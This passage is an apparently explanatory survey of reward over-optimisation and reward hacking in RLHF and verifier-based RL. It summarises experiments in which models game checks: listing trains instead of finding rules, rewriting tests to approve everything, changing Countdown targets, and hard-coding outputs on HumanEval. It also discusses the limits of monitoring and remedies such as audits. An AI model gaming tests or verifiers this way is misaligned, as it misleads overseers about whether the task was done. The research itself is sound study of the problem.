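Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same α fit every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in β have a large effect because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises its height from 1.8 to 2.2.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and found that size made little difference to over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. They had thought the larger policy might over-optimise sooner.

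The divergence, in nats, at which the gold score peaks depends on the method, so it isn't a general safety limit. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found a less clear pattern for data than for proxy size.

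Three researchers at MIT propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026. They separate two budgets: M, the number of comparisons used to fit the proxy, and K, the divergence the policy is allowed. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The most that any policy can gain, over a base policy that ignores reward, is

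σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The divergence budget and the data budget each limit how much the policy can raise the average reward. If the reward is normally distributed, K nats of divergence can raise its average by at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so on average they are worth no more than the base policy's choice. At best, the policy picks the best of 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The researchers also construct comparisons and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when both budgets are large.

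They recommend setting K near ln(pM), which is 6.9 nats for M = 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01. With ten times as many comparisons, the recommended K would rise by only 2.3 nats, and the ceiling would rise from 3.9σ to about 4.5σ.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √ln M (R² between 0.97 and 0.99 with noiseless labels). Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. But for the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted about as well as √ln M, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers only selected or reweighted sampled answers, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

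The bounds explain why the gold score stops rising, but not why it falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so a larger divergence budget can never lower the expected gold score. The proxy has to be systematically wrong for the score to decline. With a known reward, the data ceiling disappears, and this model gives no reason to limit K.

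These results are for comparisons collected before optimisation starts. Gao and colleagues also worked out what should happen if developers retrain the proxy on fresh comparisons during the run. With k stages, each covering a distance of d/k, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

In the example, splitting the 20 nats into two stages would add 1.2 to the peak score of 1.8. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in each stage and that the distances can be added. The researchers didn't test it, but it is consistent with the Atari experiments, where persistent reward hacking appeared only with frozen reward models.

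### Whether a KL penalty does more than stop training early

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with KL penalties of several strengths. The strength of the penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so they describe its effect as "akin to early stopping".

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as the exact solution of the penalised objective predicts. But the gold score did not measurably improve, so the penalty only widened the gap between the two scores.

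They mostly used default PPO settings, and had seen some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to those settings. Their runs without a penalty were still restrained, because PPO limits each update, which also slows the policy's drift from its starting point. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

Even if the KL penalty is only a form of early stopping, it may be useful, because a penalised run can settle without anyone having to know when to stop it. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, used a learned reward to train models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. With a well-tuned KL penalty, divergence grew only very slowly after the early improvement, and the smaller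 model won 50–55% of comparisons, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning.

They then replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The smaller model still won about half its comparisons, even with the bonus set to zero, but only at a tenth of the learning rate. The larger model never beat its starting point, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with the KL penalty. Only the larger model collapsed, although the two ended at almost the same divergence.

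This result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because the comparison is between runs of equal length, not policies at equal divergence. The penalty clearly affected where a run ended up, but these runs don't show whether it leads to a better policy at a given divergence. The penalty also has to be tuned. Çağatan and Akgün found that small changes in its coefficient could turn a good run into an over-optimised one, and that the right value differed between models trained on the same data.

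Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tried to do without the penalty by changing the reward model. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary proxy. For each prompt, it samples 64 responses, finds the one that the current reward model scores highest, and lowers that response's score relative to a reference response. A second term in the objective keeps the reward model's predictions consistent with the recorded comparisons, which prevents it from lowering every score. Over many rounds, responses whose high scores aren't supported by the comparisons should stop scoring highest.

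They trained 1-billion-parameter policies with PPO on both kinds of reward, with and without a KL penalty. Another language model judged the policies' summaries against human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proxy | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary proxy | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

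*Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, the version listed for NeurIPS 2025, has the subtitle "KL Regularization is Not Necessary" and adds that PET greatly reduced the reward model's bias towards long responses. The table supports the subtitle for this task. It also shows that a policy can be very far from its reference and still be good, so a large divergence isn't itself a sign of reward hacking. But PET beat the ordinary penalised run by only 0.6 percentage points, and the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues also came close, at 39.2%.

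Xu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for PET applies only to best-of-n policies. They prove that the best-of-n policy chosen by the pessimistic reward does nearly as well as any other that the comparisons cover, provided the network can represent the true reward. Best-of-64 moves only about 3 nats from the model it samples, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a PPO policy at a divergence of 114.

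One test of PET used a known reward, a sentiment classifier that both labelled the training pairs and scored the finished policies. PET without a penalty scored 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for DPO and 91.8% for penalised PPO on the ordinary proxy. The test did not include a policy trained directly on the classifier, which is the obvious option when one is available, and the classifier's score does not show whether the text was still readable. Pessimism corrects for gaps in a reward model's training on unfamiliar outputs. An exact reward has no such gaps, so PET gives no reason to drop a penalty meant to keep the text fluent.

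### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened and divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell.

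With weak penalties, performance peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under IPO, the method that aims for a fixed margin between winner and loser. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted them about as well.

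Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that many different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives each of them 50% meets this condition, but so does one that gives each 1% and the remaining 98% to C, which appears in neither comparison. In a small simulated task with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

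Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which the policy's implied reward ranked pairs predicted the win rate well. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a reward's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful it is for training a policy.

This is a reason not to convert an exact reward into a fixed set of pairs. A program or classifier can score whatever the policy writes next, including answers like C, but a fixed dataset can't.

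### What a gold model cannot show

In all of these experiments, over-optimisation appears as a gap between the reward the policy trained on and the gold score the researchers measured. If a policy trained on the gold model itself, the two would be the same. The gold score might level off, or fall because the optimiser was unstable, but it couldn't fall because the policy had optimised it too well. This is true by construction, so failing to see such a decline would not be evidence that exact rewards are safe. The experiments measure how much is lost by estimating a reward from comparisons, but not whether that reward was a good one to optimise.

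Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their set-up leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually intend, which a real project also has. Labellers may, for instance, choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. The later studies use GPT-4 or another language model as the judge, which changes the stand-in but doesn't remove the problem.

The stand-in may also share the proxy's mistakes. In the 2022 experiments, both used the same GPT-3 design, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores are substantially correlated. An answer that both models overrate looks like a real improvement, so the curves could understate over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for policies that can.

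The riddle shows how a gold model can be wrong. When Gao and colleagues raised n to 30,000, the winning answer described a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets in water and damages vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge". Training on the gold score would therefore have rewarded a policy for switching from the sponge to the pothole.

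## Experiments with rewards computed by checkers

If over-optimisation comes from estimating a reward, developers could avoid it by training only on tasks where a program can check the answer. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, an open reasoning model trained largely with rule-based rewards, gave roughly this reason for not using neural reward models. It said that such models can be hacked during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. A rule that compares the final answer with a stored one needs no retraining, and persuasive wording can't change its result.

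DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and so do most of the experiments below. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. Each answer then gets an advantage:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. If only one answer in a group of eight satisfies a pass/fail check, it has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.4.

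### Dropping the KL penalty

GRPO originally included a KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that recent RLVR projects such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 have generally removed it so that the policy can move further from its starting point, though the Kimi team kept it for stability. Two 2025 papers argued for removing it. The DAPO paper argued that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length will move far from where it started anyway. The paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, a simplified version of GRPO, argued that the penalty keeps the policy where a learned reward model is reliable, which is not a concern with a rule-based verifier. Dropping the penalty also saves the compute needed to run the reference policy.

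This argument addresses only one of the penalty's purposes. The penalty is also meant to keep text readable and preserve what the model learned earlier, and an accurate check of the final answer does neither. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning while training on such checks.

The argument also assumes that the checker is as reliable on the policy's later outputs as on its early ones. This is reasonable when the checker compares an answer with a stored number, but much less so when it runs a test suite. Programmers usually write tests to catch honest mistakes, and a heavily trained policy may write programs unlike any honest attempt. A test suite can therefore be reliable only for some programs, even though nobody fitted it to data.

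Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of automatic reward. One was a rule that checked the final answer and gave extra points for the required format. The other was a score from 1 to 5 from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which was given the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response. The table shows the policies' true accuracy on test problems.

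| Training | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty cost the smaller policy 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger policy collapsed without a penalty and improved by 18 points with one. The researchers saw unpenalised training produce answers full of extra brackets and new HTML tags, which fooled a judge that had the correct answer in front of it. So the case for dropping the penalty holds up for the rule and fails for the judge, though both rewards are automatic and both use the right answer. (The 0.5B figures average three runs, but the 1.5B figures appear to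 come from single runs.)

Gradient regularisation, the method in the last row, replaces the KL penalty with a different one. If J is the average reward, the policy maximises

J − γ · |∇J|²,

where γ sets the strength. The extra term steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when their weights change a little. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward. A wrong answer with one odd arrangement of brackets may fool the judge while a nearly identical answer does not. If true quality varies smoothly between similar outputs, such a jump must be a scoring error. In their runs with the judge, the size of the gradient rose as hacking began.

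They prove a version of this for continuous actions and a policy with normally distributed noise, so the proof doesn't cover text. They also acknowledge that their method could favour the hack if the reward is wrong across a broad, flat region. They saw no such case, but a program that always reports that its tests have passed may well be an example, since it works on every problem however the rest of the answer is worded.

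The method also helped with the rule, which gave wrong answers points only for format. Without the method, the small policy concentrated on the format points, which were easier to earn, and its accuracy suffered. Ackermann and colleagues count this as a kind of reward hacking. Each check was correct, but the total gave format more weight than the designers intended.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

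Other experiments measure the gap between passing the check and doing the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound. The models had to write a logical rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". They were explicitly asked for the underlying pattern, but the verifier checked only whether the rule labelled every train in the example correctly.

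A list that says train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound and so on passes this check without explaining anything. Some models wrote such lists. GPT-5 once wrote its list in the form of a rule, which called a train eastbound if it had car 0_1 or any of several other individually named cars.

To expose such answers, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and check the same rule again, a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. Colours, lengths and other attributes stay the same, so the new problem has the same logical structure. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a rule that mentions train 0 fails because train 0 no longer exists. An answer that passes the first check but fails the second is a shortcut.

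The benchmark has 1,000 problems in four difficulty tiers. The table gives results for the hardest 250, with the hacked share calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Passed both checks | Shortcuts | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
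| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | about 60% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0% |

By the ordinary check, GPT-5 nano would have beaten GPT-5 on these problems, 77% to 50%.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the others took any. But they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts either. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts in the study. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts but also produced many more real solutions.

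The Olmo models provide better evidence than the comparison between companies' models. Olmo 3.1 had the same set-up as Olmo 3 but a longer period of RLVR, and it took 13 shortcuts across the benchmark, while Olmo 3 took none. The researchers then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary check and the other by the check after renaming. In the first run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, the two scores stayed together throughout.

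The first run shows reward hacking without clear over-optimisation, since real performance stopped improving but did not fall. The second shows that a better checking program can sometimes stop the hacking, without human judgement once someone has noticed the problem. The renaming test can still pass a rule that explains no more than a list of names. For example, a rule that lists the full description of each eastbound train, car by car, would pass as long as no westbound train matched.

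### What a model learns before reinforcement learning

A policy-gradient method can reinforce only what the policy writes, so the starting model matters. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied where the first hacks come from. It turned the game of Countdown, in which players combine a few numbers to reach a target, into a programming task with two files. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other holds the test. The model returns edited versions of both files and earns a reward if the returned solution passes the returned test, with a further reward for format.

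The researchers separately check the expression against the original problem and never use the result in training, so they can count accepted errors exactly. In one problem, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target was 57. A model with 3 billion parameters could only produce 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175, so it changed the target to 175. Another model rewrote the test so that it approved everything.

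Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models. Only two learned to exploit the loophole, although it was open to all eight throughout. The other six got better at the puzzle.

The researchers then followed the common practice of first fine-tuning the models on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It wrote 16,000 solutions and occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. The researchers kept the 15,599 solutions that earned the reward, as a developer without access to the true score would. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were wrong solutions that the checker had accepted.

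This fine-tuning changed the outcome for some models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, still hardly cheated immediately after it. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, their true scores fell as their rate of cheating rose to between 80% and 90%. Llama 3.1 8B had the same fine-tuning, but its rate of cheating stayed near zero, and Khalifa and colleagues can only guess why.

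Sampling may explain why so few examples could matter. A policy that cheats in 1.2% of its answers will produce at least one cheat in about 9% of groups of eight, compared with about one group in 12,500 for a policy that cheats once in 100,000 answers. On a problem that the policy can't solve, a lone cheat is the only answer with a positive advantage. Fine-tuning also weakens any KL penalty measured from the fine-tuned model. The KL divergence from switching entirely to a behaviour is 4.4 nats if its probability under the reference model is 1.2%, compared with 11.5 nats if it is one in 100,000.

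In a further test, the researchers fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were examples of cheating. Higher shares led to earlier cheating in all three small models tested. Llama 3.2 3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time whatever the share, while Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the lowest share and around half with the two higher shares.

Fine-tuning also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, whose fine-tuning data included o4-mini's cheats, almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target instead.

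The set-up made it easy for the model to find a way to cheat, because the prompt said that the model would be rewarded only if the test passed and asked it to return both files. These rates therefore don't show how often models would cheat when they can't edit the tests. The prompt also told the model to reach the target by arithmetic, so changing the target wasn't a legitimate reading of the task.

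The cheating carried over to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding exercises, the models could see up to three tests per problem. Another language model, GPT-5 nano, judged whether solutions that passed these tests had cheated, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. Its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial. The hacked share rose from 4% before any training to 41% after both stages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The rates were lower on a harder set of problems, at 10% to 14%. The models had learned to tamper with a test on Countdown, but on HumanEval they wrote answers to fit the tests, so they had learned something more general than a single way to cheat.

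### When the hacked share grows

In these experiments, wrong answers that the verifier accepted sometimes came to dominate the policy's outputs and sometimes didn't. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that separates the two cases. They assume a fixed pass/fail verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They also assume that training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate in infinitely small steps, with no KL penalty.

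Let p be the pass rate and q the hacked share. Correct answers then have probability p(1 − q) and accepted errors pq. Training can only raise p, but the probability of a correct answer changes at the rate

(1 − q) · (rate of change of p) − p · (rate of change of q).

The first part is the gain from passing more often, and the second is the loss from errors replacing correct answers among the passes. If the loss is larger, the reward rises while correctness falls. Performance can therefore improve, at least for a while, even as the hacked share grows.

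To find out which way q moves, Moya and colleagues sort all outputs into correct answers (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability. This is the direction in which to move the model's weights to make the group more likely as fast as possible. The log odds that an accepted answer is an error are z = ln(q/(1 − q)), which equals the log-probability of H minus that of G. As the weights follow the gradient of p, z therefore changes at the rate

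(s_H − s_G) · ∇p.

The gradient of p can be written in two ways. Passing means landing in G or H, so ∇p = p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H]. Passing also means not landing in N, so ∇p = −(1 − p)s_N. Multiplying the first equation by 1 − p and the second by p, then adding them, gives

∇p = p(1 − p)[ s_G − s_N + q(s_H − s_G) ].

Substituting this into the rate of change of z leaves

p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² ].

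The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. The first term, which Moya and colleagues call correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. This could happen, for instance, if learning to finish in the required format helped short, copied answers more than long derivations. The second term, hack bias, is never negative, and it grows with q because errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of the passes.

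The simplest policy has one output in each group and a separate adjustable score for each output. Its leakage is −1 and its bias is 2q. The bracket is then 2q − 1, so the more common kind of passing answer becomes even more common relative to the other.

This behaviour is very different from that of the KL-penalised optimum, which has the same hacked share on each prompt as the reference policy. In the earlier programming example, the optimum at β = 0.25 had 85% correct programs and 8.5% accepted errors. Suppose the simple policy starts from the same 20% correct programs and 2% accepted errors, and follows the gradient with no penalty. When it reaches the same pass rate, it has about 92.5% correct programs and 1.4% accepted errors. If it starts instead from 2% correct programs and 20% accepted errors, the results are swapped, and it ends up cheating about 92.5% of the time.

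So a KL penalty can help or hurt, depending on whether correct or incorrect answers were more probable. Moya and colleagues give an example with a related penalty, which applies to changes in the relative probability of two accepted answers. If the policy has come to favour the correct answer more than its reference did, the penalty undoes that improvement.

A real network's outputs share weights, so the leakage can take other values and the threshold of one half doesn't apply in general. Moya and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation where they could compute every probability. The policy chose among correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses, each described by four numbers, and started with a pass rate of two thirds. Correctness rose throughout when the initial hacked share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the start when it was 50%.

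They then fixed the hacked share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. With a starting leakage of +1, correctness began to fall early. With −1 it fell later, and with −3 it rose throughout. Whether the same verifier, with the same initial error rate, leads to hacking can therefore depend on what the policy's failures look like. The quantities in the condition change as the policy does, so a developer can't rely on calculating it once at the start of training.

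A developer would also need to know which accepted answers are wrong in order to calculate any of this.

### What the training record cannot reveal

The data that training produces cannot show whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues let a monitor see all of this data, including every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient and the policy's weights at each step. They compare a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both, so given the same random choices, training takes the same path and leaves the same record. An alarm based on that record therefore goes off equally often in both worlds.

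Knowing that some accepted answers are errors doesn't help to find them. For any division of the accepted answers into correct ones and errors, swapping the two labels gives a division that fits the training record equally well. So no method that uses only this record is guaranteed to reduce errors without reducing correct answers, because a method that does so under one division reduces correct answers without reducing errors under the reversed one. This argument resembles that of Everitt and colleagues about a faulty reward sensor, which has a similar consequence for control.

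This result also covers the KL penalty, although the penalty does limit how far the policy can move from the reference. On the exact gradient path, a policy that starts at the reference with pass rate p₀ never exceeds a divergence of (1 − p₀)/β, because the pass rate can rise by at most 1 − p₀. In the programming example, p₀ is 0.22. Combined with this bound, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the rate of accepted errors rises by no more than 10 percentage points only if β is at least 39. At that strength, even the best policy raises the pass rate only from 22% to 22.4%, so training would have little benefit.

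Gradient regularisation has the same limit, since its correction depends only on the reward and its derivatives. If a verifier accepts everything, the gradient is zero and there is no correction, however many answers are wrong. In Moya and colleagues' simulation with a small neural network as the policy, gradient regularisation allowed accepted errors to increase. This doesn't contradict Ackermann and colleagues' results. Odd formatting that fools a language model may be a sharp peak of the reward, whereas the errors in the simulation had no such feature to distinguish them from correct answers.

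These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible division into correct answers and errors, but they don't show that monitoring fails in practice. A person who sees test answers typed into a program knows something about what programs are for, which excludes most of the divisions that the proof allows. Helff and colleagues' renaming test similarly relies on the knowledge that a train's name can't matter. The theorems do imply that such knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the verifier, and that more verdicts from the same verifier can't replace it.

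### Checking some of the accepted answers

Moya and colleagues use audits to find out whether an accepted answer is really correct. From the audited errors, they estimate the direction in which the total probability of errors rises fastest, then push the weights the opposite way. This could also suppress correct answers, which share those weights, so the researchers remove the part of the correction that lies along the gradient of the pass rate. To a first approximation, the pass rate then keeps growing as fast as before, so any probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct answers. They call this method projected audit correction.

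If the audits cover all the errors that the policy can produce and the correction stays strong enough, they prove a limit on the hacked share at time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−at) · q(0) + (D / 4a) · (1 − e^(−at)).

Here a measures the strength of the correction, and D is an upper limit on how strongly leakage and bias push towards errors. The initial hacked share decays exponentially, but steady pressure can leave a remainder of up to D/4a.

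They tried the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing each 1 or 2 with a pair of digits, and the model had to apply it to a string of six digits. An answer was correct only if all 12 resulting digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also included a hint with the last two digits right and mistakes in the others, so a model that copied the hint would pass without doing the task.

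The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 answers, with no KL penalty. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
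| GRPO, projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO, projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Without audits, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the model almost stopped doing the task. This is over-optimisation. The program computed every reward correctly, but its check covered only part of the task. Errors outnumbered correct answers at the start, which favours errors in the simplest version of the theory, though the researchers did not measure the leakage in this model.

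The results with full auditing are not very surprising, because reliably rechecking every answer the verifier accepts amounts to using a better verifier. In the theory, subtracting the full gradient of the error probability from the gradient of the pass rate leaves the gradient of the probability of a correct answer, which is what a perfect verifier would supply. The partial auditing result is more useful, because auditing a quarter of accepted answers cut the projected method's average from 293 audits per run to 72 and lost only 2 points of correctness.

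Projection made little difference to the final result, but the method reached it in fewer rounds. On a separate set of prompts, with full auditing, the projected method had reached 85% correctness after 5 of the 20 rounds, compared with 66% for the unprojected method.

This was an easy case for auditing because there was one obvious kind of error, it was common from the start, and the auditor never made a mistake. Like an inspection before training, audits can miss a very rare trick, but they sample from the policy as it changes. Once 5% of accepted answers use a trick, 72 random audits have about a 97% chance of catching at least one example. People could do these audits, which would give human judgement a part in training even where a program computes the reward, though they would judge single answers rather than compare answers.

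### Cheaper sources of the missing information

For some tasks, a program can detect a hack even if it can't check the solution. In Countdown-Code, a cheat has to change something it should have left alone, such as the test or the target, and comparing the files before and after will show the change. Khalifa and colleagues used this to reduce the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, so a cheat still earned more than a failure but less than an honest solution.

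Such a deduction breaks the tie in reward between correct answers and accepted errors, which a KL penalty cannot do. In the programming example with β = 0.25, a reward of 0.5 for an accepted error instead of 1 would reduce the hacked share at the optimum from 9% to a little over 1%. The researchers tested the deductions on Qwen2.5-7B after the contaminated fine-tuning, which had made it cheat the most. Cheating fell below 20%, larger deductions reduced it more, and the true score kept improving. The largest reduction on HumanEval was from 38% to 15%, even though the detector had seen only Countdown problems.

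Instructions were less reliable. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to modify the test, and tried a second version with a stern warning. Both suppressed cheating quickly, but the true score settled near 40% with the first and fell to zero with the second. A low rate of cheating therefore isn't enough to show that a remedy worked, because the model may also have stopped solving the problems.

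The researchers also tried the reverse, known as inoculation prompting. During training, the prompt included a sentence telling the model about the loophole, and the model exploited it nearly 100% of the time. When they removed that sentence after training, the cheating almost disappeared. The true score dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

Removing the cheats from o4-mini's solutions before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning and produced the highest true score of any condition, about 78%. Filtering needs an exact check of every example, but only once, before training begins, whereas a deduction needs a detector running throughout. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering where such a check is feasible and a deduction otherwise. Filtering can't always prevent cheating, because two of their eight models learned to cheat without seeing any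 of o4-mini's examples.

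## Failures that remain when every rewarded answer is correct

Even a checker that never accepted a wrong answer would score only what it checks, and only on the training prompts. Comparing a final number with a stored one is close to perfect checking, yet policies trained this way can bluff, and their outputs can become less varied and hard to read.

### Guessing

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the policy's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing has an expected reward of p, while abstaining always gets 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero. This holds even when p is 1%, where 99% of guesses are false and get the same reward as abstaining.

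Deducting λ for a wrong answer changes this. A guess then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 3, when it is more than 75% likely. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) credit this rule to Chow, who published it in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer, and they credit Kalai and colleagues with applying it to language models. They also cite Song and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable maths problems. Adding such problems to the training set, with a reward for refusing them, restored the refusals.

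The deduction for wrong answers has to suit the model. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially got 70% of its answers to school maths problems right. With a deduction of about 9, under which a model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident, it stopped answering almost entirely in both runs. With a deduction of about 3, it kept answering. A policy that could judge each problem separately should have kept answering the easiest ones even with the larger deduction.

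A reward that counts only correct answers encourages guessing, because it treats a wrong answer the same as declining to answer. That suits someone who cares only about the number of correct answers, but it is an incomplete specification for someone who will act on them. A KL penalty does little to fix this. Suppose the policy can't tell which of its guesses are right and can choose only how often to answer. Its optimal odds of answering under the penalty are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(p/β), where p is the chance that a guess is right and β is the weight of the penalty. If the reference policy answers half the time and p is 10%, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 answers 60% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, even a 1% chance of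 being right multiplies the odds of answering by about 22,000.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward instead. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

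p − [ p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² ] = p² − (q − p)².

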